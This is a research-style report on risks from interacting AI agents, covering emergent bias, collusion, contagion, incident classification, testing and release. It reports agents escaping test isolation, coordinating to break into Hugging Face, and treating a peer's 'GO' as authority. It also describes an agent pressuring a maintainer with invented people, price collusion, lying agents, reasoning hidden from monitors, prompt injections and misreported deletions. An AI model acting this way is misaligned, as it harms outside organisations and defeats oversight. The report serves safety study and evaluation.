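Evidence suggests that separately built models share some weaknesses but not all. An evaluation cited by Reid and colleagues found that when two models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. But even models from the same developer can have different weaknesses. The self-copying texts that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested infected GPT-5.4 and one Claude model but not another Claude model. An owner who buys from two developers therefore gets some protection, but doesn't know how much.

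Different models can also fail together because they share an environment. Anderson is concerned about places that many agents read, such as a widely used website or an AI company's main code repository. If something there causes agents to misbehave, many could do so at about the same time, even though none had a harmful goal beforehand.

### Norms and biases that no agent started with

Repeated contact can give a group habits that its members didn't have. The main reference for this is *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024). As Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues summarise it in *Agentic Microphysics* (2026), groups of language-model agents with no central control settled on shared conventions and could develop a bias that individual agents did not show in isolation.

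A simple model makes this less mysterious. Suppose agents must agree on one of two names, A or B, and an agent tested alone picks each half the time. The agents then meet in random pairs. When two disagree, the one that said B switches to A 60% of the time, and the one that said A switches to B 40% of the time. If x is the share of agents using A, the expected share after a round of meetings is

x + 0.2x(1 − x)

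Starting from 50%, the share of agents using A rises to 55% after one round and about 89% after ten. The bias is in how agents respond to disagreement. Testing one agent alone involves no disagreement, so it can't reveal the bias. If A and B were suppliers or job candidates, the agents would end up strongly favoring one, although each had looked impartial in individual tests.

In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Huang, Jiang and colleagues looked for a much wider range of group failures. They built 15 simulated situations, each with fixed rules and a definition of failure set in advance. They changed one feature of the interaction at a time, such as who could talk to whom, and repeated each version several times.

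In one situation, three agents, A, B and C, shared a processor. Each had a job with a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage, but only 20 hours were available at a price they could afford. An agent that had just finished a stage could move one of the others to the front of the queue. In four of six runs, A moved C ahead of B, sometimes explaining that it wanted an ally. C returned the favor in four of the six runs. When favors were free, A and C tended to use all 20 affordable hours (6 + 6 + 4 + 4), and B never finished. A fee of $80 per favor made the alliance temporary.

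Huang and colleagues class this as a failure, and for B it was, but the rules left the agents few good options. If they had taken turns, the three first stages would have used 18 hours, leaving too little cheap time for any second stage, and no agent had enough money for the expensive hours. Taking turns would therefore have finished no jobs, while the alliance finished two. An organisation that owned all three agents might prefer the alliance, but separate owners would have reason to object.

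Failure rates varied widely in other situations. Agents that had to divide up a set of tasks, some less rewarding than others, failed to cover them all within five rounds in 9 of 18 runs. Each set of conditions was run three times, with anywhere from zero to three failures. Sellers raised prices together or kept them high in one of five runs under one set of instructions, none of five under another, and three of five under a third. These counts show that the failures can happen, but with so few runs they are a poor guide to how often they would.

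Huang and colleagues also found that discussion tended to pull groups towards the majority's view, even when the agent chairing the discussion had initially opposed it. Warnings against collusion or unfairness often did not stop the behavior while the rules still rewarded it.

### What OpenAI and the AI Security Institute disclosed

In August 2026, two organisations reported that agents in their tests had joined in each other's unsanctioned actions against outside parties.

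OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests in July in which agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. Some found a way to leave messages for each other and to get online. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for a way to pass their tests. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198.

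METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the main board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but reasoned that it would help the others.

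One exchange shows how a peer could override an agent's doubts. According to OpenAI, an agent recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as permission and carried on, although the second had no authority to give it.

Other agents refused. Some left after reading the board, and one reasoned that the activity was "clearly unethical" and concluded, "We won't." One agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access but raised an ethical concern about its own idea, and another agent rejected the plan. A few agents took destructive steps to stop a transfer of private data.

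The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had announced a smaller incident on 4 August. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

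One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used these. The runs were meant to be independent, and nobody had given the agents a way to communicate with each other.

Both incidents reached real organisations and people, but they began in tests that differed from ordinary use in several ways:

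- **Safeguards:** OpenAI had not applied the protections and monitoring that its public products have. It later measured how often a model attacked infrastructure in the same kind of test, and found that the standard ChatGPT set-up could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse.
- **Access and instructions:** AISI had given its agents open internet access and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible by permitted means.
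- **Awareness:** AISI can't say for certain when its agents understood that their actions were real.
- **Origin:** The OpenAI agents all ran on that company's own models. At AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

In each incident, one organisation ran all the agents, so neither is an example of agents with rival owners working together. OpenAI thinks that training its agents to work in teams may have taught them to seek each other out. It is unknown whether they would help an unfamiliar company's agent as readily.

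### Single-agent faults, multiplied?

A sceptic could reply that none of this is a new kind of failure. An agent that would never break into another company's computers won't do it because a stranger sends it a message. On this view, developers should fix the individual agents, and the group will then be safe.

The August incidents partly support the reply. Most of the actions that AISI catalogued came from one agent's sustained effort, and the models behaved very differently from one another. At OpenAI, the agents on the board were a small minority of the tens of thousands the company had launched. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The 90% that joined the attack were therefore not typical agents, and may have been inclined to do such things anyway.

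Correlated failure fits the reply even better, because each agent fails by itself. But an owner couldn't work out the risk from the individual failure rate alone. One of the two delivery fleets was more than 100,000 times as likely as the other to lose ten agents in a day, even though both had the same individual failure rate.

The off-switch result looks like the clearest counterexample, but a sceptic could reply that its test for corrigibility is too easy. In the model, an agent is corrigible if it waits when all the others are off. If the test required an agent to wait *whatever the others did*, a group of agents that passed would always wait, and corrigibility would compose. This is a good answer, but a government that distrusted its rival might not want the safer system. In the cable example, a country whose system always waits gets 2 when the other side acts, instead of the 3 it could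 have had.

Pierucci and colleagues separate risks that arise between one agent and its tools from risks that arise among agents. The OpenAI incident contained both. A single agent can cheat on an impossible task, but when an agent stops because it recognises an action as wrong, then starts again because another agent says "GO", the interaction has changed its behaviour. Anderson also cites a study by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone, which is hard to explain as individual failures multiplied by the number of agents.

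It is less clear that groups can do things their members can't. Anthropic compared 45 agents searching 15 software projects for security flaws together with agents searching separately. With Mythos Preview, the cooperating group found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21, but the group also processed about four times as much text and searched more widely. In the code that both covered, they found flaws at a similar rate for the amount of text processed. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the group found mostly different flaws.

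METR found that some of the agents at OpenAI ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing so that the others could learn from the results, an advantage a lone agent lacks. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers among those with little of their budget left, and sometimes pressed them hard. METR concluded that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running single agent probably would not have. But it cautioned that it's hard to tell how much the cooperation helped, since the agents sometimes got in each other's way and, during the period METR studied, never found the general method of cheating they were after.

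## What classes of incident are there, and what do the records show?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were cheating on a test, breaking into a company's systems and encouraging each other. Someone recording AI incidents could file the attack under any of those descriptions, but only the third would help a reader find cases in which AI systems influenced each other. How common such cases appear therefore depends on how people classify incidents, and researchers have proposed several schemes that don't match.

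### How researchers sort the failures

A minor incident shows how the schemes differ. In mid-2025, four agents in Sage's AI Village experiment were organising an event. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. According to Reid and colleagues, Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name instead of replying that there was no list, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. All four searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

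For Hammond and colleagues, who sort failures by the agents' aims, the search counts as miscoordination, because the Village agents shared a goal. Their scheme also has seven risk factors that can lead to miscoordination, conflict or collusion:

- Information asymmetries: agents have private information, which makes deception and failed deals more likely.
- Network effects: a small change in some agents, or in who is connected to whom, changes what the whole group does.
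- Selection pressures: training or competition favours agents with undesirable habits.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to each other create feedback loops and become hard to predict.
- Commitment and trust: agents can't make believable promises or build a reputation, so they miss deals that would help both sides.
- Emergent agency: a group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has.
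- Multi-agent security: groups of agents create new kinds of attack and new weaknesses.

The empty file is a clear case of a network effect. Other incidents fit several factors at once, so a count by factor would include some of them more than once. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the factors can overlap and may be incomplete. The scheme also doesn't separate failures that one company could fix from those that need several companies to act.

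Reid and colleagues build their scheme around that distinction. When one organisation runs every agent, the main failures are misunderstandings and errors that spread. They put the AI Village list in this group and call it *shared-understanding drift*. When several organisations accept common rules, their interests may differ, so agents may also bluff in negotiations, exhaust a shared resource or collude on prices. Open environments add further dangers. One agent can pose as many, which security researchers call a *Sybil attack*. A few agents can gain control of the directories and ratings that others rely on. An agent can also copy itself and keep running after its owner tries to shut it down.

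This helps an organisation work out which failures it can deal with alone. But the scheme covers only agents built on language models, and it assumes that an organisation governs at least one of them. It therefore leaves out the Austin robotaxis and a sale between two private individuals' assistants.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) covers only harm to a whole system or a large part of one. It examines which kinds of *emergent behaviour*, meaning group behaviour that no member's own behaviour explains, could cause such harm. In an imagined electricity grid, trading agents might rush in the same direction, collude without an agreement, make prices chaotic or develop their own way of communicating. In an imagined welfare system, interacting agents produce an implicit form of social scoring. Scenarios like these can reveal risks that nobody has recorded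 yet, but they can't show how likely those risks are. The paper also excludes incidents like the AI Village list and the Austin standoffs, which were too small to threaten a whole system.

All three schemes start from theory or scenarios at least as much as from records. *Institutional AI* (2026) contrasts Hammond and colleagues' approach with that of Cemri and colleagues, who identified fourteen failure modes from more than 1,600 annotated records of agent teams. These fall into three groups: poor specification or system design, misalignment between agents, and failures in checking or ending a task. Categories drawn from records are less speculative, but they can only cover what happened in those records. A single developer ran each of these teams, so collusion between rival owners' agents could not have appeared.

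Two schemes can also classify the same failure differently. Hammond and colleagues treat attacks that spread between agents as multi-agent security problems. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) has a category for multi-agent risks, but it lists instructions that a compromised agent plants in another agent's messages under prompt injection. A search of its multi-agent category would miss such an attack.

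### Seven classes of incident

An outsider often can't find out what agents want or who governs them. The table therefore sorts incidents by what an observer could see happening:

| Class | Trigger | Early sign | Example | Strongest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | Systems block each other and no rule decides who goes first | Repeated small moves without progress | Three companies' robotaxis in Austin | Separately built systems in the world, but very few cases |
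| Escalating conflict | Systems have incompatible instructions and treat each other's work as an attack | One system keeps undoing another's work, by stronger means each time | Three Claude agents rewriting one program | Laboratory only, with copies of one model |
| Runaway feedback | Each system reacts to a number that the other's reaction changes | A price or volume grows by a similar percentage each cycle | Two booksellers' $23 million textbook | Separately owned systems in the world, but simple ones |
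| Collusive outcome | Sellers' systems expect rivals to match a price cut | Margins rise although costs and demand have not changed | German petrol stations | Separately owned businesses in the world; language-model agents in the laboratory only |
| Contagion | An agent passes on a claim or instruction without checking it | The same unsupported claim turns up in several agents' work | The AI Village's list of contacts | Separately built agents with one owner, in a public experiment |
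| Correlated failure | Systems share a model, data, a tool or a situation | Separate systems make the same mistake at about the same time | Trading firms' automatic pauses on 6 May 2010 | Separately owned systems in the world; language-model agents in the laboratory only |
| Harmful group behaviour | Agents encourage each other to go beyond their task | Agents open a channel that nobody gave them, or treat a peer's message as permission | The attack on Hugging Face | One company's test, which reached a real outside company |

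Every class has some evidence, but the real-world cases of runaway feedback, collusion and correlated failure all involved software much simpler than today's agents. Most of the evidence on language-model agents comes from systems with a single owner. Some failures that the table leaves out are supported only by argument. For example, Reid and colleagues note that nobody has yet observed agents taking control of shared infrastructure at scale.

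The early signs justify a closer look but don't prove that something is wrong. For example, Wikipedia's bots undid each other's edits hundreds of thousands of times, but most of this was routine maintenance. An incident can also belong to more than one class. On the day of the flash crash, runaway feedback drove down the price of E-Mini futures, and falling prices then triggered trading pauses at many firms at once.

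### How databases file an event with two AI systems

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, has an entry on the collision between a Waymo robotaxi and a Serve Robotics delivery robot. The entry lists Waymo, Waymo's driving system and the Serve robot's navigation system under developers and deployers, and it names Serve Robotics only as the party harmed. Serve's navigation system is therefore listed among the systems that allegedly harmed Serve. The entry has no field for what each machine did or how one affected the other.

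Software classified the collision under "Lack of capability or robustness". This category comes from *The AI risk repository* (2024), by Slattery and colleagues, which also has a category called "Multi-agent risks". That category may not have been available, because the database describes a version of the scheme with 23 subcategories and more recent work uses 24. A search for incidents labelled "Multi-agent risks" would therefore miss the collision. The database also compares the text of entries to suggest similar incidents, and the three it suggests each involve only one AI system. They are incidents between a Waymo car and a bus, a delivery robot and a freight train, and a robotaxi and the police.

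The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically collects and classifies events from news sources around the world. It can therefore find only events that make the news, and if an article mentions only one of two AI systems, the software is unlikely to detect the second. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Waymo collision also relies on a single news report, which was possible because somebody had posted a video. People are unlikely to film less visible incidents, such as three customer service agents overpaying the same customer.

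Reid and colleagues explain that companies discover many subtle failures internally and have reputational reasons not to disclose them. They cite two cases that did become public: an agent deleted the emails of Meta's alignment director, and a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database. Each caused dramatic damage and involved a single agent.

Incidents are also harder to detect and report when they arise from interactions between AI systems. Companies usually benefit when their agents collude, so they have no reason to report it, and their customers see only a price. When a hostile instruction spreads between systems, each company may notice only an odd request. A shop that believes its chat users are human may record an agent's strange behaviour as that of a difficult customer. The small number of recorded incidents is therefore weak evidence that such incidents are rare, but it doesn't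 show that they are common either.

The best-documented cases are unrepresentative. METR could study the Hugging Face attack in detail because OpenAI ran all the agents and had their records. When rival companies own the agents, no one starts with a complete set of records, so the incidents that matter most for open environments are the hardest to reconstruct.

### What a useful report would contain

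To explain the three-way standoff in Austin, an investigator would need the following from all three companies:

- Logs with synchronised times, showing what each car detected, what it did and, where possible, what it expected the others to do.
- The exact software versions, because an update could change the cars' behaviour and make the event impossible to reproduce.
- The instructions and limits in force at that moment, including any orders from remote staff.
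- The owner of each car, an identifier for the individual vehicle, and the name of whoever had the authority to move it.

Accurate records can still mislead if they come from only one side. Reid and colleagues imagine a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on computer hardware. During several days of negotiation, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start, then agrees to a price above the new one. The seller's log would show an ordinary sale, and the buyer's current settings would suggest that the agent had ignored its limit. A record of when the agent checked its limit would show that it hadn't checked again after the correction.

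For incidents between companies, Reid and colleagues recommend that each company sign the record of its own agents' actions. A signature commits the company to its account and makes later changes detectable, but it can't prove that the actions took place. Even complete records may not show a single cause, because sometimes many reasonable actions add up to harm. In such cases, which Reid and colleagues call *diffuse causation*, the incident report has to cover all the agents that took part.

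### What can outsiders learn from Moltbook?

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents could post, comment and vote, opened in early 2026 and looked like an ideal place to observe agents in the open. Its founder had an AI write all the code. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was among those impressed by how the agents seemed to organise themselves.

Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, then found that outsiders could read and change the site's data. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database had 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents each. Anyone could register huge numbers of agents, and people could pose as agents when posting. The site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI system.

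The average of 88 agents per owner isn't enough to tell how independent the agents were. If every owner had the same number, the chance that two randomly chosen agents shared an owner would be about one in 17,000. But if one person owned a third of the agents, the chance would be at least one in nine. A hundred agents that appeared to agree could then include dozens with the same owner and perhaps the same instructions.

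Gal Nagli of Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The number of owners alone doesn't show how much the agents did by themselves, because someone with 88 agents might write every post or leave them all to run unattended. Nagli's stronger evidence is that the site had no way to distinguish posts written by people from posts written by agents. Readers couldn't reliably tell either whether a post about AI agents wanting privacy was an agent's own idea, an agent following its owner's request or a person's joke.

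Moltbook posts collected before 1 February, when the site closed the last known security gap, are unreliable records because they may have been altered. The Institute for Security and Technology explained in *Lessons from Moltbook* that the exposed credentials would have let an attacker act as an agent, including by editing or deleting its posts. Wiz confirmed that it could alter existing posts.

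Reid and colleagues cite a study by Riegler and Gautam that found 506 attempted prompt injections on Moltbook in 72 hours, 60 of them duplicates from one source. Moltbook provides good evidence that people or agents tried to manipulate other agents in an open setting, but very little evidence of how often they succeeded. Readers can't tell from a post which agents read it or what those agents did next. The agents' owners might have known, but nobody outside could link a post on Moltbook to an action on someone's computer.

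### What do experts expect?

With so few usable records, researchers have also asked experts for their judgement. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They used the *Delphi method*, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. The experts rated 24 risks, including multi-agent risks, for the next five years.

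The five risks with the highest expected severity were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. Multi-agent risks were not among them. "Competitive dynamics" here means a race between developers or countries, not competition between agents.

Even so, the experts gave each of the 24 risks a more than 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, assuming that society takes practical steps to reduce them. Either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of over $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so multi-agent risks might qualify without killing anyone. The flash crash briefly wiped out about $1 trillion, but experts might disagree about whether to count such a loss, since prices recovered.

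The percentages are also hard to take literally. If each of the 24 risks had exactly a 5% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%

The risks overlap, so the figures aren't a forecast, and it seems they can't be added together or treated as measured frequencies. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of expert belief and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across their 10% reference line.

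*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked respondents which technical research would do most to prevent severe harm from AI. They rated how important each area was and how much progress $10 million could bring within two years. Each area's score was the product of its two average ratings, and research on interactions between agents consistently ranked highly.

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, but only 53 rated at least one of the 105 areas, producing 546 assessments, or about five per area. The top-ranked area, on how AI abilities emerge as models grow, got a perfect 5 for importance from just three people. If one of them had answered 4, its score would have dropped from 21.25 to 19.83 and it would have fallen to third place. They call the results directional for this reason.

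The respondents also chose which fields to rate, and the survey encouraged them to stick to their own expertise. Many were invited because they had written a leading paper in one of the fields. People who study interactions between agents were therefore more likely to rate that research, and they may have gone into the subject because they already thought it important.

Both surveys took place before Moltbook became widely known and before OpenAI and AISI disclosed their incidents in August 2026. Neither had a separate question about agents with rival owners.

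## Can such interactions be tested before deployment?

Developers have few recorded incidents to learn from, so ideally they would find dangerous interactions before releasing their agents. But there are far more possible interactions than anyone can test, and no developer has all the systems involved.

### Too many combinations

As with joint training, the number of combinations in joint testing grows rapidly. Fifty AI systems in one market form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs and 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 groups of three. If three versions of each system are in use, there are 11,025 pairs of versions from different systems. If each version also runs with ten different sets of instructions, there are more than 1.1 million pairs. Testing each pair in several settings would require still more tests.

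A developer concerned with just its own system has only 49 counterparties to test, but getting access to them is difficult. Although it can pay to use most rivals' models, a shop's agent also has private instructions, tools and memory, which the shop has little reason to share.

Testing a sample works well only for common problems. If 12 of the 1,225 pairs fail badly, a random sample of 100 pairs has about a 64% chance of including at least one of them. On average, it would miss 11 of the 12.

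### Scripted counterparties

When the other system isn't available for testing, the simplest substitute is a set of scripted messages. OpenAI built a test of this kind after its agents used a message board to coordinate their attack on Hugging Face. In the test, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an agent has a browsing task but no internet connection. It can reach only a simulated message board, where the scripted messages encourage it to disclose private information, promise favors or approve illicit access.

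Both models in the test found the board in at least 97.5% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed the improper instructions in 52%. The newer GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions.

A script allows a fair comparison because every model sees the same messages. But it can't respond to what a model does, whereas the agents on the real board could answer each other's doubts. OpenAI revised the test repeatedly to bring out the unwanted behavior, so the 52% figure doesn't estimate how often that behavior occurs in ordinary use. If OpenAI tailored those revisions to the older model, they may also have exaggerated the newer model's advantage.

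### Mixed-model simulations

Counterparties that run on real models can respond to what an agent does. GT-HarmBench and the maze experiments in *The Collaboration Gap* paired different models, but only for a single decision or a short conversation. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. The agents could vote on new laws, trade credits and write public posts. They could also steal, punch each other and burn down buildings, although the rules forbade it. Agents that ran out of energy were permanently removed.

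The researchers ran five towns with the same roles and rules. In four of them, all the agents used the same model, and the fifth mixed the four models. All ten agents survived in the Claude Sonnet 4.6 town, which had no crimes, while the Grok 4.1 Fast town lost its whole population within four days. The mixed town ended with three survivors. The table shows crimes as a share of all actions:

| Model | Single-model town | Mixed town |
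|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's behavior depends partly on the agents around it, so a safety certificate for a model on its own is incomplete. Grok's tenfold drop is the best evidence for this, but the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and one of them committed nine of their ten crimes. The evidence that Claude got worse is much weaker: three crimes, all by the same agent, in 8,168 actions. The figures come from one run per town, and other runs had similar overall outcomes but different numbers.

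The result of such a test also depends on what the researchers count. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases, an agent asked others for credits and claimed to have none, although its account showed that it had some. Automated scoring was unreliable. A language model flagged 28 deceptions in the mixed town, but the town's records confirmed only 12. Some of the false alarms were truthful reports of other agents' crimes.

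### Long-running open-ended worlds

Some errors take weeks to develop. Sage's AI Village, whose agents pursue open-ended goals, has run long enough to show them. Kozobarich followed it as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The Village began with four agents running two hours a day and has grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) puts its cost at about $50,000 a year.

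Every 40 actions, a Village agent decides what to add to its memory file, and it condenses the file when it gets too long. Kozobarich found that the agents tended to keep their conclusions but lose the doubts attached to them. In one project, the agents built an online tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automated rejection. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer was using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. A test that stopped on the day of the rejection would have missed the later claim.

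Corrections from people didn't always last either. In a game where any agent might secretly be a saboteur, the others voted out Claude Code after a technical failure. An administrator confirmed that the failure was real, but the agents didn't reverse their vote. One agent later recorded that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

The Village can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but it is a poor way to find their causes. Nobody reran the charity campaign with a different memory system or a single model, so it's unclear which feature caused the claims to grow. The Village's agents also don't belong to rival owners.

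### Field trials

Researchers can also give agents real accounts and invite people to cause trouble. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) did this for two weeks in *Agents of Chaos*, with six agents and twenty AI researchers. Each agent had its own virtual machine and could use email. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, and each of these groups had its own chat server.

The trial uncovered at least ten significant security breaches. One agent gave a list of 124 emails to someone who was not its owner. Another, called Ash, wiped its own email set-up to protect a secret that a non-owner had told it. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the message on the email provider's website.

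The next day, Ash's owner asked it to post about what had happened, and it did so on Moltbook. An agent from outside the laboratory then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. The researchers heard about this from acquaintances. No test plan would have included that agent, because nobody in the trial knew it existed.

Kozobarich describes another case from the trial, in which two agents correctly rejected an attempt to manipulate them. Both had relied on the same sign of identity, which an attacker could have compromised, and they treated their agreement as extra confirmation. A test that scored only the final decision would have passed them despite this flaw.

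Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that weaknesses exist, which takes only one example of each, and did not estimate how common they are. People initiated most of the agents' actions, so the trial provides better evidence on how agents handle manipulative people than on how they handle each other.

### Explaining group behavior from local rules

None of these methods comes close to covering 19,600 groups of three. A developer could test far fewer groups if the same conditions caused the same failure in many of them. Pierucci and colleagues propose searching for such conditions, an approach they call *agentic microphysics*. They focus on the rules of local interaction, such as who can message whom, what each agent can see, whether agents act in turn and what they remember. The designer of a shared platform can change these rules without access to anyone's model.

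Researchers would start with a group failure, such as collusion, and propose local rules that might be enough to cause it. They would then simulate agents under those rules to see whether the failure appears, and look for a change that prevents it. In *EAIR*, Ma and colleagues similarly stopped most failures by changing a workflow's controls. Finally, researchers would compare the simulation with data from real use.

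For Pierucci and colleagues, a successful explanation has to meet three conditions:

- The proposed rules produce the failure in a simulation.
- The explanation identifies the process that leads to the failure, without building the result into the model from the start.
- Evidence from real use supports that process.

The method was applied to a simulated news feed modelled on Moltbook. Agents looked through 48 items in random order and endorsed almost only those in the first few positions. Visible likes affected their choices among those top items, but many likes had no more effect than a few. Agents almost never endorsed items near the bottom, however popular those items appeared.

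Because the order changed each time, a preference for the top positions would not by itself lead agents to the same items. It would do so on a site that showed everyone the same ranking, and whoever controlled the ranking could direct the attention of many agents at once. A platform's designer could reduce this risk by varying the order, even without knowing which agents will visit.

The experiment does not meet the third condition, because it does not show that agents on the real Moltbook choose this way. Even a close match would leave some doubt, since different processes can produce the same pattern, as happened with the reverts between Wikipedia's bots.

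### What developers report

Developers publish *system cards*, which describe a model's abilities, its risks and how they tested it. On 26 August 2026, Anderson wrote that Vending-Bench Arena was the only multi-agent evaluation in system cards, apart from some basic capability tests in the Claude Opus 5 card.

Two cards published shortly afterwards contain more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, compares a single agent with teams on 166 tasks that involve rebuilding a program. A team of five took half as long as a single agent to reach a score of 0.6, but cost more. The agents all had the same goal, so the test measures how well one company's agents divide up work, not how they behave towards agents built by other developers.

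OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, published two days later, comes closer. Besides the message-board test, OpenAI examined the models' written reasoning on difficult cybersecurity tasks like those that led to the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol speculated about other agents and the possibility of contacting them in 43% of a sample of runs. Astra did so in under 4%, and arguably tried to make contact in 0.2%. OpenAI acknowledges that these tests don't measure how often agents contact others working for the same user, a behavior it had noticed in internal use. The tests also don't include another developer's agent.

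Independent researchers have built more multi-agent tests, but these are also far from open environments. Li and colleagues reviewed 40 safety benchmarks and found that all the multi-agent ones used closed simulations with a limited set of tools. One of these, AgentLeak, checks for private information in the messages between agents as well as in their final answers. Checking only the final answers would have missed 41.7% of the violations.

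### Do test results predict behavior in use?

A model's score on one safety test may be a poor guide to its score on another. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks and compared the rankings. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), which is no better than chance. The benchmarks covered different risks, including harmful requests and prompt injection, so a model could be safer in one respect than another. Even so, a company can't assume that an agent that scores well on refusing harmful requests will also be safe when it meets an unfamiliar counterparty.

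Agents may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, which OpenAI lists as a limitation of its results. An agent that expects to be graded might ignore a tempting message, while one that thinks the situation isn't real might take risks it would otherwise avoid. Researchers can look for signs of suspicion in a model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating.

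Models should be less likely to suspect a test when the tasks are more realistic. OpenAI simulated Astra's use on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as its predecessor. This approach is harder to apply to interactions between agents, because a recorded counterparty was responding to the old model and might have responded differently to the new one.

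Even an accurate result can quickly go out of date. If each of the 50 systems is updated four times a year, retesting its 49 pairs after every update would take 50 × 4 × 49 = 9,800 tests a year, eight times as many as the first round. Many updates will make little difference, but it's hard to know which ones. In Vending-Bench Arena, Claude's willingness to join cartels changed completely between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Shapira and colleagues even had to upgrade their agents' software during their two-week trial.

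### Learning from a gradual release

A developer can instead release an agent to a small group, watch what happens and then expand access. This avoids several problems with simulations. The counterparties have their real instructions and current software, and the developer doesn't need to list them in advance. The most common pairings get the most testing, and agents have less reason to suspect a test because the work is real.

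OpenAI began with a restricted release of Astra inside the company. It monitored all work in which the model used tools, with a system that could alert staff to stop a job. The company reports that the internal release shaped the safeguards for the public one. But a model released internally has little contact with rival companies' agents, so much of the behavior that matters in open environments can appear only after public release.

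The cost is that real people and organisations bear the consequences of any failure. Rare failures also take a long time to appear. If one meeting in 10,000 goes badly wrong, the number of meetings *n* needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure is given by

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ = 0.95

It would take about 30,000 meetings, which would produce three failures on average. These failures might harm another company's customers, who never agreed to take part. Realistic tests can also harm outsiders, as OpenAI and the AI Security Institute found when their agents acted against outside organisations during evaluations.

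A small release can also miss failures that appear only when many agents interact. A hundred shopping agents that all switch to the same energy supplier will hardly affect its price, but a hundred thousand might. A simulation can include that many agents without affecting anyone's bill. Akkil and colleagues suggest that early data could provide a warning, because crime levels in their towns diverged within the first week. That might work for problems that build up steadily, but it wouldn't help with a price swing that begins only after most customers have an agent.

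## Who can prevent or stop harm when nobody controls every system?

If a hundred thousand shopping agents respond to the same energy price, nobody can order them all to stop. Each owner controls one agent, each website controls what it publishes, and each government can act only within its own borders. Prevention depends on what these parties can do separately and on a few things they would have to build together.

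### What an owner can do alone

A company can decide whom its agent deals with and how much it can lose. Reid and colleagues advise companies to treat every unfamiliar counterparty as untrusted, which agents often fail to do on their own. They cite a test based on Werewolf, a party game in which hidden traitors try to fool the other players. Agents playing the traitors won 70% of the games, although each side wins about half the time when competent people play.

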